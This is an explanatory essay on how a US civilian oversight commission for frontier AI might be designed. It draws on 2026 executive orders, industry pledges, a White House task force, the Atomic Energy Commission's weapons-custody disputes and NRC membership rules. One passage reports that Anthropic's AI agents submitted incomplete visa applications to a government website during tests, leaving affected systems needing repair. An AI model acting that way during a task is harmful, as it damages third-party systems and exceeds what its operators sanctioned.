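# Civilian oversight commissions for frontier AI: membership, authority and executive control in emergencies

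## What an oversight commission is, and who oversees frontier AI now

A civilian oversight commission is a standing public body of several members, led by people who are not serving military officers, with legal power to license or inspect a technology. Governments have set up such bodies for technologies that can cause large-scale harm and that both private firms and armed forces want to use. The best-known American example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and the handling of nuclear materials. As of December 2026, the United States has no counterpart for artificial intelligence. It has a testing office, an executive order, a one-page pledge by six companies and a task force of senior officials.

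### The parts of a commission

A statute for such a commission has to define its membership, legal powers, relation to the executive and conduct in an emergency.

Membership covers who chooses the members, how long they serve and how many of them the body needs to act (the quorum). A president who leaves seats empty can bring a commission below its quorum and stop its work without dismissing anyone.

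An oversight commission relies mainly on two legal powers, licensing and inspection. A license is permission that a company must by law obtain before it acts. Inspection is a legal right to enter premises, see records and systems, and question staff, whether or not the company agrees. A tour that the company offers, however thorough, is not an inspection, because the company can end it whenever it chooses.

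The executive is the president or government of the day and the departments under it, including the defense department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American law usually keeps a commission at some distance from the executive through for-cause removal, a rule that lets the president dismiss an official only for reasons such as neglect of duty or malfeasance. An independent agency is one whose heads have that protection by statute. Under at-will removal, the president can dismiss an official without giving a reason, even on the same day the official refuses a request.

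An emergency power is legal authority that becomes available, or passes to another office, when someone declares or finds an emergency. Whoever makes that finding may therefore also decide whether the commission keeps its say. A commission can also lose its say through the default rule, which is what the law provides when a commission does not or cannot decide. If a commission has too few members to act on an application, one statute might hold the applicant back, while another might let the applicant proceed as if the commission had approved.

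### What there is to oversee

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company or agency that trains them. Developers train a model by running vast amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers improve. Engineers measure the processing work, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has them can run or modify the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

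Frontier AI models keep changing, so a regulator can't rely on a fixed list of the models it covers. It needs a threshold, such as an amount of compute or a test score, and someone with the authority to set it. In June 2026 the White House gave a version of that authority to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency inside the defense department.

### Commissions that study and commissions that regulate

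The word "commission" also covers bodies that only investigate and recommend. Zoë Baird, a former senior counselor for technology to the US commerce secretary, called for one in October in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026). She wants Congress to create a bipartisan body that would deliver an initial report within six months. Its members would include congressional leaders from the relevant committees, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public interest and of business, including AI developers. They would work out what the federal government's role should be, what duties developers and deployers should have and how to enforce them, how information about risks should be shared, and which agreements with other countries, including China, are most urgent.

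Baird bases her case on two precedents. After the Cold War, when some in Congress argued that the CIA had lost its reason to exist, a congressional commission proposed turning the intelligence agencies towards newer threats such as international terrorism. In April 2002 the Markle Foundation, which Baird once ran, convened a private task force on intelligence after the September 11 attacks. Within six months the task force had a plan for agencies to share information. The 9/11 Commission incorporated its recommendations over the following 20 months, and Congress then made them law.

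These are good precedents for writing a statute but weaker ones for restraining anyone in the meantime. Baird notes that agencies began to carry out the Markle recommendations before any law required it, but those agencies were already under the president's command. Private developers are not, and a study commission could not hold up a release while it deliberated. Baird seems to accept this, since she wants Congress to require embedded independent reviewers and government safety review without waiting for the commission. AI developers can sit on a study commission with little risk because it binds nobody, but on a licensing body they would be ruling on their own products or a rival's.

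### The testing office and the June order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is the Commerce Department's model-testing office. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which, as Baird points out, builds consensus standards and has no regulatory role. CAISI can therefore test only what developers agree to show it, and a bad result doesn't oblige anyone to delay a release. A licensing body would need this kind of technical knowledge to make sensible decisions.

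President Trump's main step on testing was Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, 2026. He had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Under section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model". Officials measure the model's cyber capabilities against a classified benchmark, and the NSA director sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and others from the defense department. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, and may choose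 those partners together with the government.

No official can refuse at any point in this sequence. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Congress could still create one, but officials cannot treat the order as permission to do so. The order's mandatory provisions apply to the government itself. For instance, CISA must issue binding directives on defending civilian federal systems, and the Attorney General must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

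Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), nonetheless saw significant "institutional architecture" in the order. That description fits the order's procedures, since a licensing body would also need a threshold, a set of tests and a window for review. But two features make the order an odd foundation for a civilian commission. The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so it would miss a model with dangerous biological knowledge and middling hacking skills. And the NSA director, who decides which models are covered, is by long custom a serving general or admiral, the kind of officer a civilian commission does not allow as chair. NIST, CAISI's parent, has a consulting role in designing the overall scheme, but the order does not name it among the offices the NSA director must consult on the threshold.

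Outsiders have had little chance to judge the voluntary framework. Officials finished it by the August 1 deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, but the White House would not comment on whether it would publish the document. Semafor noted that companies outside the briefing could then face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. The executive also had ways to reach a developer other than the order, as when two Anthropic models were suspended on June 12, ten days after Trump signed it.

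### The White House Accord

Industry self-regulation took its present form on September 29, when Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes four layers of safeguards in the one-page accord. Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from gaining unintended access to technical systems. An internal team makes sure the controls work and fixes any that don't. An independent external auditor also assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the team and the auditor.

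This resembles how listed companies check their accounts, and it has the same weakness, because the company hires the auditor and the committee is part of the company's own board. In accounting, though, securities law and a regulator back the auditor. The Accord relies only on the signatories' promise, which Trump has called "morally binding". On legislation, the signatories suggested only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023.

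The administration has since set deadlines for the promises. On December 3 members of its task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the White House announced the dates, which Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have the board committees meet. The deadlines at least let the public see whether a company has kept its word. A company that misses one breaks no law, though it may lose goodwill in Washington, which could matter a good deal if it wants government contracts.

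Coverage also depends on who chose to sign, and Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six signatories. Crowell & Moring warn that the signatories' commitment to meet regularly to establish standards may raise antitrust concerns. A public regulator would largely avoid this difficulty. Private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination between AI companies to "pace" development.

### The Super Intelligence Force

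Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, a few days after ordering the executive branch to call AI "Super Intelligence." It is an interagency task force that coordinates existing offices. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The Hindustan Times, drawing on reports of the charter, names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the defense undersecretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as a member. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government. The group reports to Trump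 and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

None of the Force's leaders is a serving officer, so it is civilian in the narrow sense, but it is still weighted toward national security. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, observed that the intelligence director would now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Michael, the defense official, is to build the system through which developers give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards).

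The members of the Super Intelligence Force adopted their charter at their first official meeting on October 15. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that this started a 120-day clock, which runs out on February 12, 2027. The members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and dual-use applications, and on "model control and accountability". According to the White House, they did not discuss new laws or rules. The Force's own report to Trump had not appeared by early December.

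Its leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate late notification of incidents, but they have little power to enforce that warning until developers have a legal duty to notify. The warning followed news that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said that officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected bodies repair their systems, and that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). The reported charter leaves open whether the law should require developers to notify the government, and in October Clayton still described mandatory reporting as under consideration.

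Clayton defends this approach by arguing that governance should grow out of dialogue. He says candid exchange keeps the government informed at each step without holding developers back, and he cites the risk-management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve. He is partly right, because officials who regulate a fast-moving technology without talking to its developers will probably write outdated rules. But the comparison also weakens his case, because both agencies can demand records and punish violations under statute, and the firms they supervise know this when they talk to them. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force has no durable strategy backed by congressional authorization. Without a statute, the president can also dissolve the Force or change its members at any time.

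The Justice Department does have legal power to compel companies, and it announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will organize the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI, recommend priorities and serve as the main point of contact with Clayton's group. Prosecutors can take a company to court, but they usually do so after the harm and only where an existing law forbids the conduct.

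Some states require incident reports or audits. In mid-November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed federal proposals ranging from emergency orders by the commerce secretary to a new AI safety agency. None had become law, and Democrats were about to control Congress while Trump remained in the White House. For now, a developer ordinarily needs no federal license to release a frontier model, so no commissioner can withhold one. If Congress creates a post with that power, the design will depend on who can refuse a developer and who can overrule or replace that person.

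## Civilian control: what the Atomic Energy Commission held and what it lost

The United States has already given a civilian commission control of a new technology that its armed forces wanted. On January 1, 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), from which the NRC descends, took over the wartime bomb program from the Army. It owned the country's plutonium and enriched uranium, the plants that made them and the bombs themselves. Its five commissioners were civilians, and the president could remove them only for cause. Yet by September 1952 President Truman had agreed that the armed forces should hold every atomic bomb kept abroad, and as many at home as they needed to be ready for war. The act that created the commission had given him this power, so he didn't need a new law.

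### Two bills for a commission

Congress had two main bills before it, and both would have created a commission. Officials and lawyers working for the War Department drafted the May-Johnson bill, and on October 3, 1945, Truman urged Congress to pass it. Many scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb program, campaigned against it, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute on December 20. *The May-Johnson Bill*, a chapter of the history *The Manhattan Project: Making the Atomic Bomb*, records that General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, defended the commission's sweeping powers, arguing that only government control could prevent misuse. McMahon's bill also kept the government monopoly, and the dispute was over how large a part military officers would have in running it.

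The May-Johnson bill would have put atomic energy under a part-time board, with a full-time administrator and deputy to run the work. According to the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), 1978), serving officers could have filled any of these posts. Stephanie Hinnershitz, in *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (National WWII Museum, 2021), describes a narrower provision, under which civilians would normally have held the two full-time posts but the president could have appointed officers in circumstances such as a declared security threat. Even under that provision, the military could have run the program day to day when control of it mattered most.

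Truman signed a version of McMahon's bill on August 1, 1946. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (US Congress, 1946) provided for five full-time commissioners and barred them from any other "business, vocation, or employment". That rule would have kept out a serving officer, although the clause on commissioners does not use the word "civilian". According to *The McMahon Bill*, another chapter of the same history, Groves disliked the full-time requirement because he thought part-time posts would attract more eminent people. Time reported in 1946 that the House wanted to give one seat to a military representative but gave way to the Senate in conference. The director of the Division of Military Application, a post below the commissioners, had to be a member of the armed forces and kept his rank while he served.

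The Act treated anyone not currently serving in the military as a civilian. Lewis Strauss, one of the first five commissioners, had been a rear admiral in the Navy. A year after the Act, Congress set a stricter test for the new post of secretary of defense, barring anyone who had been on active duty as a regular officer in the previous ten years. Legislators creating an AI commission would have to choose between this test and the looser one, which would let a general become chair within days of retiring.

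Researchers from Chicago and Oak Ridge told Congress that under the May-Johnson bill neither the commission nor the administrator would be responsible to the president "or any other authority", and that secrecy rules would protect both from criticism. They feared this lack of accountability as well as military influence. The 1946 Act partly addressed both fears. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He also appointed the general manager, who carried out the commission's executive work, and the Act did not limit the grounds for removing that officer.

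The bills were most alike on ownership. The May-Johnson bill would have given its commission sole custody of raw materials, plants, technical information and patents. The 1946 Act made all fissionable material (the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction) the commission's property, with compensation for previous owners. It also made the commission the exclusive owner of production plants, except research facilities too small to make enough material for a bomb. Congress also told the president to transfer all existing weapons to the commission, a transfer Groves opposed.

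The scientists had also objected to the May-Johnson bill's penalties for security violations, a fine of $100,000 and a prison term that accounts give as either five or ten years. The McMahon Act was no more lenient. Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if a jury recommended it, and up to twenty years in prison otherwise. In *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (2018), Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, counts these punishments among the late changes that thwarted some of the scientists' aims. The Act gave civilians control of atomic energy but did little to reduce how large and secretive that power was.

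### How the military could appeal

The Senate's all-civilian commission would have left the armed forces with no formal say over weapons they might have to use. Groves persuaded Senator Arthur Vandenberg to address this, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016). Vandenberg said he would not accept "a single closed door" to the military or to Congress, and his amendment created the Military Liaison Committee. The secretaries of War and the Navy chose its members and set their number.

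The procedure first required the commissioners to consult the committee, and keep it fully informed, about every atomic energy matter that the committee itself thought related to military applications. These included the development, manufacture, storage and use of bombs, the allocation of material for military research, and the control of information about weapons. The committee had to keep the commission informed about the two departments' own atomic work. It could also send the commissioners written recommendations, which they were free to reject.

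If the committee concluded that something the commission had done, planned or failed to do was adverse to the responsibilities of the War or Navy Department, it could refer the matter to the secretaries of both departments. If either secretary agreed, he could take it to the president, whose decision was final.

No military officer could veto the commission's decisions. An objection from the Military Liaison Committee reached the president only if a civilian cabinet secretary chose to refer it, and the Act did not require the commissioners to stop work in the meantime. But the committee decided for itself which matters were military, and it could also appeal when the commission failed to act, so the commissioners could not defeat a request simply by ignoring it.

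The Act gave the commissioners no equivalent right of appeal against the armed forces. In November 1947 David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, complained to an admiral on the committee that nobody had told the commission about a coming training exercise with nuclear weapons, so it had been unable to send observers. He said he expected better treatment in future, but he could do little more without going to the president.

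The committee's power to define its own subject would have much wider effects in AI. Officials can usually tell whether a dispute is about a power reactor or a bomb, but a frontier model that writes software for a hospital may also be able to find weaknesses in an enemy's network. A liaison committee with the 1946 powers could call almost any decision about such a model military and send it to the president. Congress kept the committee when it rewrote the law in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (US Congress, 1954), but anyone copying the arrangement for AI would do well to have someone outside the military decide which matters the committee covers.

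Section 6 of the 1946 Act also let the president, without waiting for an appeal, direct the commission "to deliver such quantities of fissionable materials or weapons to the armed forces" as he thought national defense required. The commission could make bombs only with his express consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year, and he decided how much fissionable material it should produce. Wellerstein notes that the delivery clause concerns custody, or physical possession of the weapons, and that no clause in the Act covers their use. The Act only makes the president the mediator between the commission and the armed forces, although people often cite the delivery clause as the legal basis for his power to launch a nuclear attack.

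### The custody dispute

The armed forces began asking for the bombs almost at once. On November 12, 1947, General Lewis Brereton, chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, wrote to Lilienthal that the services needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be ready to use them. A week later, Lilienthal answered this argument by saying that the commission held the weapons under an executive order, so only the president could change the arrangement.

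The two sides argued their cases most fully in late May 1948, when the commissioners and the committee visited the weapons laboratories in New Mexico. *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history (Hewlett and Duncan 1972), describes the meetings in detail. General Kenneth Nichols, who led the services' joint atomic organization, argued from two military principles: in an emergency, every weapon in a battle plan had to be under a single command, and a weapon was reliable only if its users had already taken it apart, repaired it and put it together. In a memorandum after the meetings, he added that when "two masters" control one function, people can fail to act because they are confused about whose job it is. His concern was reasonable, since a country under attack has little time to work out which agency should open the storehouse.

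Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, had spoken the day before and argued for the commission on engineering grounds. Test explosions in the Pacific that April and May had made almost every component of the stockpiled bombs obsolete. If the services took custody, they would often have to send whole weapons back for modification. Inspections also showed the scientists what to improve, as well as whether a bomb worked, and Bradbury doubted that military technicians could learn to identify improvements. He thought speed depended on transfer procedures that both sides had worked out in advance, whether civilians or military personnel carried them out.

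Donald Carpenter, a former arms company executive who had replaced Brereton as the committee's chairman, proposed a compromise in which the services would take custody and the scientists would have access to the weapons for their research. The commissioners refused at a meeting on June 18. Most of their scientific advisers also preferred to leave custody with the commission, but they seemed to believe that the military could learn the technical work in time, and they suggested handing over part of the stockpile. Bradbury's case was therefore a good reason to delay the transfer but a weaker one for keeping the bombs in civilian hands permanently. To argue for permanent civilian custody, Lilienthal had to rely on the principle of civilian control.

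Lilienthal met James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, on June 23. He told Forrestal that in tests a message from the president had taken no more than thirty minutes to reach Sandia, the base where the military trained its bomb assembly teams. He also conceded that the commission could not keep custody of bombs at bases in England. The next day Soviet forces cut the last land link between Berlin and West Germany. Truman soon sent B-29 bombers to Europe, but the bombs stayed in the United States in the commission's custody.

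Forrestal and Lilienthal took the question to Truman on July 21. Carpenter read Forrestal's long memorandum aloud, and Lilienthal then spoke informally about civilian control. On July 24 Truman announced that the whole atomic program, including custody of the weapons, belonged with "the civil authorities". In a later letter to Forrestal he gave four reasons: public policy, the close relation between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements, and the general world situation.

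The commission had won by persuading the president. If Truman had decided the other way, the commissioners would have had no legal ground for keeping any bombs. Hewlett and Duncan show that Lilienthal prepared well. On June 30 he learned from Clark Clifford, an aide to Truman, that the president was determined to keep custody civilian. In the following days the budget director told Lilienthal of his own and Secretary of State George Marshall's opposition to military custody. Truman told Forrestal that they might look at the question again after the fall elections.

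Meanwhile the commission's practical control over the stockpile weakened. By 1950 the military was doing most of the inspection and maintenance at the storage sites, under AEC supervision. At one permanent site, code-named Baker, the commission had 11 people and the armed forces had about 500, some 200 of them guards. The civilians could keep the records and direct the troops, but they could hardly have stopped the troops from taking the weapons.

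Truman then transferred the weapons to the military in stages. The first bombs came in two parts, a large assembly of explosives and electronics and a small nuclear core, and could not produce a nuclear explosion without the core inserted. On June 14, 1950, Truman approved the permanent transfer of 90 assemblies without cores for training. The Korean War began later that month. Over the summer he let the military store more of these assemblies in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier, while the commission kept the cores in the United States, ready to be flown out. The commissioners had been persuaded to support the first of these moves by the argument that, with the heavy parts already in place, there would be less to airlift and bombers could strike much sooner.

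In the spring of 1951 Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, somehow found out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked Truman for a small number of complete weapons. He and the other commissioners had assumed that the AEC could give its views on any such request. Truman had already decided to approve it when he saw Dean on April 6, but Dean came away with the impression that the president would consult the commission and the State Department before using a bomb. The weapons reached Guam in late June, with the Air Force chief of staff as the president's personal representative for their custody. By then at least one commissioner thought AEC custody was "an empty concept".

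On September 10, 1952, Truman approved a general rule that gave the Defense Department custody of the weapons abroad and of as many in the United States as it needed for "operational flexibility and military readiness". The commission would keep the rest, and the president alone would still decide whether to use any of them. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, agreed in June 1953 to send abroad one core for each assembly already on ships and on territory where the United States needed no other country's consent. The military gained full custody of all the weapons at its own sites in 1959, according to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense.

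Truman used a power that section 6 had always given him. A Pentagon lawyer had confirmed in April 1950 that the president could order the transfer of complete bombs and that no law prevented the Defense Department from receiving them. Those who fought for civilian custody in 1946 had won it only as an initial arrangement, which lasted as long as the president wanted to keep it.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

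In 1949 the commission faced a harder question than custody of existing weapons. Some officials and scientists wanted to build a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that would draw much of its energy from fusing light atoms. The commission's relations with the military were already poor. In May the Military Liaison Committee had sent it much larger requirements for bombs, which Lilienthal considered arbitrary, and Truman had ordered a review of production. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, and after Truman announced this on September 23, demand in Congress for more weapons grew.

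The commission sought advice on the hydrogen bomb from its General Advisory Committee, nine civilians whom the president appointed to six-year terms. The committee met from October 28 to 30, 1949, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, whose security clearance the commission later withdrew. Its members advised against an all-out effort to build the bomb as fast as possible, and in November a majority of the five commissioners also opposed it. Military leaders and their allies in Congress, where the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the commission, pressed for the bomb. On January 31, 1950, Truman decided to go ahead.

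The commission's for-cause protection made no difference to the result. Truman could not lawfully have dismissed the commissioners for unwelcome advice, but he had no need to, since section 6 let him direct their work on weapons whether or not they agreed. The protection may still have been useful, because advisers who know that a president can fire them for an answer are likely to think harder about which answer he wants. But it protected only the commissioners themselves, and Congress would have needed a different rule, such as a requirement for the commission's consent, to give their advice any force.

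Truman could order work on a thermonuclear weapon, but the commission's laboratory at Los Alamos still had to find a design that worked. Hewlett and Duncan recount that the original idea looked less promising by June 1950, and that the physicists Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller contributed to a new approach in early 1951. The first thermonuclear device exploded in November 1952. Even after losing the argument, the commission kept influence because it employed the people who knew how to do the work. An AI commission would not have this advantage if frontier developers employed most of the experts.

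### Civilian control and independence

Both disputes are easier to understand if civilian control is distinguished from independence. A technology is under civilian control when the people who decide about it are not serving officers. A commission is independent to the extent that its decisions stand even when the president dislikes them. The AEC was always civilian, but it was never independent on weapons, because the president approved its production, could order it to hand over what it had made, and settled its disputes with the military. Civilian control continued even when Truman, himself a civilian, transferred custody of bombs from the commission to the Air Force, since the armed forces could not use them without authority from him or someone to whom he had delegated it.

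The commission had more independence in civil licensing. Under section 7 of the 1946 Act, it could license civil uses of atomic energy, and revoke those licenses, without asking the president in each case. A single body can therefore act as the president's agent in some of its work and as an independent regulator in the rest. Over time, though, the first role seems to have affected the second. Hewlett and Duncan write that by 1952 the commission was no longer unique in its independence and special status and was becoming "an integral part of the Executive Branch". This is unsurprising, since it had spent those years expanding the nuclear arsenal on the president's orders.

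The distinction also applies to the present arrangements for AI. The Super Intelligence Force is under civilian control, which mattered most to the scientists of 1945, but it has no independence from the president. A bill that provided only for "civilian oversight" of frontier AI could create the same kind of body by statute.

Some people would reply that the president should have this authority over weapons. Voters elect the president and can remove him or his party from office, but they do not elect commissioners, who under the 1946 Act generally served for five years and whom even the president could not dismiss over a policy disagreement. If three of the five commissioners could have refused to hand over bombs during the Berlin crisis, they would in effect have been making foreign policy, and perhaps deciding whether the country could defend itself. Nichols's memorandum likewise rested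 on the idea that authority over the means of fighting should run directly from the commander in chief. Lilienthal argued that the president should leave the bombs with the commission, but he always accepted that the choice was the president's.

This reply seems right about who should hold or use a weapon, since it is hard to think of a good reason to let unelected experts overrule an elected president on the country's defense. But it relies on voters being able to judge what the president has done, and in nuclear matters they often could not, because basic facts were secret. The size of the stockpile was so secret that when Lilienthal briefed Truman on it in April 1947, the written report left the number of bombs blank, and Lilienthal gave the figure, about 13, aloud.

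The reply also leaves room for the president to hear from a commission before deciding. In July 1948 Truman received papers from both sides, listened to them in the same room and then gave his reasons. In April 1951 he approved a transfer of complete weapons before hearing from the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned them. He made the final decision both times, but only in 1948 did he hear the case against the military's request from the people best placed to make it. Congress could require that kind of hearing by law, with written advice from the commission and written reasons from the president, without taking the decision away from him. A hearing would take some time in a crisis, which is a real objection, but the 1951 transfer to Guam was not so urgent, since the weapons arrived more than two months after Truman's decision.

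The argument from elections is weaker for civil licensing, where the president commands no forces and a private company wants permission to sell something. In 1974 Congress separated this work from weapons work by splitting up the AEC, whose duty to promote nuclear power had conflicted with its duty to regulate it. The NRC took over the regulation of reactors and nuclear materials. Responsibility for designing, building and testing nuclear weapons went first to a short-lived research agency and then to the Department of Energy, whose secretary sits in the president's cabinet.

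## Membership: who sits, for how long and on whose choice

When Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974, it gave the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the same five full-time seats and protection from removal without cause that the AEC had. Under the NRC's founding statute, the president appoints each member, with the Senate's consent, to a five-year term that starts on July 1. The first five members received terms of one, two, three, four and five years so that one seat would open each year. Anyone who fills a seat vacated mid-term serves only the rest of that term, which keeps the terms staggered after a resignation or dismissal. No more than three members may belong to the same party, a limit the AEC never had, and three members make a quorum.

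The president also picks the chairman and can name a different one at any time. The chairman has one vote, like every other commissioner, but supervises the staff, divides up the work and spends the budget within policies set by the full commission. A new president can therefore put an ally in charge of the agency long before gaining a majority on the commission. On January 21, 2025, his first full day in office, Trump made David Wright chairman, according to *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

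### How soon a president gets a majority

If every member serves a full term and the Senate confirms successors promptly, a president who takes office on January 20 can fill one seat that July and one more each July after that. The third appointee arrives about 29 months into the 48-month term, and until then most of the commissioners are earlier presidents' choices. The fourth arrives in the last summer of the term, so the next president starts with a commission on which the predecessor chose four of the five members.

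Adding seats delays the majority further if Congress lengthens the terms to match and still lets one expire each year.

| Seats and terms | Appointees needed for a majority | When a president who takes office in January 2029 gets them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seats, 3 years | 2 | July 2030 |
| 5 seats, 5 years | 3 | July 2031 |
| 7 seats, 7 years | 4 | July 2032 |
| 9 seats, 9 years | 5 | July 2033, in the next presidential term |

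Long terms have a particular drawback in AI because knowledge of the field goes out of date fast. A commissioner whose five-year term ended in June 2026 would have started in July 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Congress could choose three-year terms to keep members' knowledge current, but with three seats the president would then have a majority after 17 months.

Fixed terms also limit how quickly a president can appoint members only if sitting members serve out their terms. In January 2025 the next three NRC terms to end were Wright's in 2025, Annie Caputo's in 2026 and Bradley Crowell's in 2027, so Trump was due to make his third appointment in July 2027. He reached his third appointment on December 22, 2025, about 18 months early. In June he had dismissed Christopher Hanson, whose term ran to 2029, and Caputo had resigned at the end of July. Ho Nieh took Hanson's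 seat, Douglas Weaver took Caputo's, and the Senate confirmed Wright for another term. Weaver's first term had only six months to run, but he had a new five-year term by early June 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

Early departures from the NRC were once rare. Geiger (2026), in *The transformation of the NRC*, reviewed the careers of all 42 people who have served on the commission. Only three resigned early between 1977 and 2010. Of the ten who left from 2010 onward, starting with Dale Klein's resignation that year, seven resigned early and one, Hanson, was dismissed before his term ended. A plan that relies on staggered terms to slow a president down should probably allow for one or two seats opening early.

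Congress must also decide what happens when a member's term ends before the Senate has confirmed a successor. The NRC statute does not let members stay on, so the seat is left empty if the Senate is slow. Members of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may remain for a limited time until a successor arrives. That keeps the commission staffed, but a member who stays on and hopes for another term has a reason to please the president.

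### What a party limit changes

A limit of three seats per party caps a president's gains but does little to delay them. If the president's party starts with two of the five seats, it needs only one more for a majority. It can gain that seat in the first July, about five months after the inauguration, or have to wait until the third July if its own two seats expire first, as was the case when Trump took office in 2025. Once the party holds three seats, the president must fill the other two from outside it.

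The president still chooses those outsiders. By custom, presidents often accept names from the other party's Senate leaders, but the NRC statute doesn't require this. It also doesn't require outsiders to belong to the opposing party, so a president could pick a sympathetic independent. Geiger counts seven independents among the 42 commissioners, though only one joined after 1986.

The limit also does not guarantee the minority party any seats. In November 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee approved Danielle Thumann Severs as the third Republican on the five-seat Federal Communications Commission, which had only one Democrat. TV Technology's *Senate Commerce Committee Approves Thumann Severs for FCC Commissioner* reported that the committee's Democrats boycotted the vote because the White House had not paired her with a Democratic nominee. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, replied that nothing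 requires the president to nominate in pairs and that the law "merely says" no more than three commissioners may share a party. He was right about the law. On the NRC, three members of one party could form a quorum and decide everything while the other two seats were vacant. Because a decision needs only a majority of those present, two votes could be enough.

Paired nominations still happen. On November 12 the White House named one Republican and one Democrat to each of two financial regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The Block's *White House sends crypto-relevant picks to fill SEC and CFTC seats* (2026) reports that these were the first such nominations in about a year. Congress could turn the custom into a rule for an AI commission by barring any party from taking a third seat until at least one has gone to someone outside that party. To keep the majority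 from forming, the opposing party might then refuse to confirm anyone, so the rule would need a deadline.

### Expertise and outside interests on the NRC

The only qualification the statute requires of an NRC commissioner is US citizenship. Still, Geiger found that 74% of commissioners had at least a bachelor's degree in science, engineering or health physics. Political experience, meaning work for Congress or the White House or as a political appointee in a nuclear agency, has become much more common: about a fifth of commissioners had it in the early decades, compared with 14 of the 20 who have joined since 1996. Geiger cautions that nobody has shown a link between any of these backgrounds and how well a commissioner does the job.

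Three of the five current NRC commissioners have worked in the nuclear industry, compared with about a fifth of all commissioners past and present. Matthew Marzano was a reactor operator, and Nieh and Weaver each ran regulatory affairs for nuclear companies. But Nieh also spent more than 20 years on the NRC's staff and is the first commissioner to have served as a resident inspector, an official stationed at a power plant. A rule against appointing anyone who has worked in the industry would have excluded him too.

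The NRC statute instead keeps the 1946 Act's ban on other employment while members serve. The law for the old Federal Power Commission went further and disqualified anyone who owned stock or bonds in a power company or was "in any manner pecuniarily interested" in one. A similar rule would matter a good deal for AI because developers pay many of their researchers partly in shares. Researchers would have to sell those shares before joining the commission, which can be difficult while the company is still private. But a commissioner who kept the shares could gain from refusing a license to a former employer's rival. Neither statute's membership clause stops commissioners from taking jobs with regulated companies after they leave.

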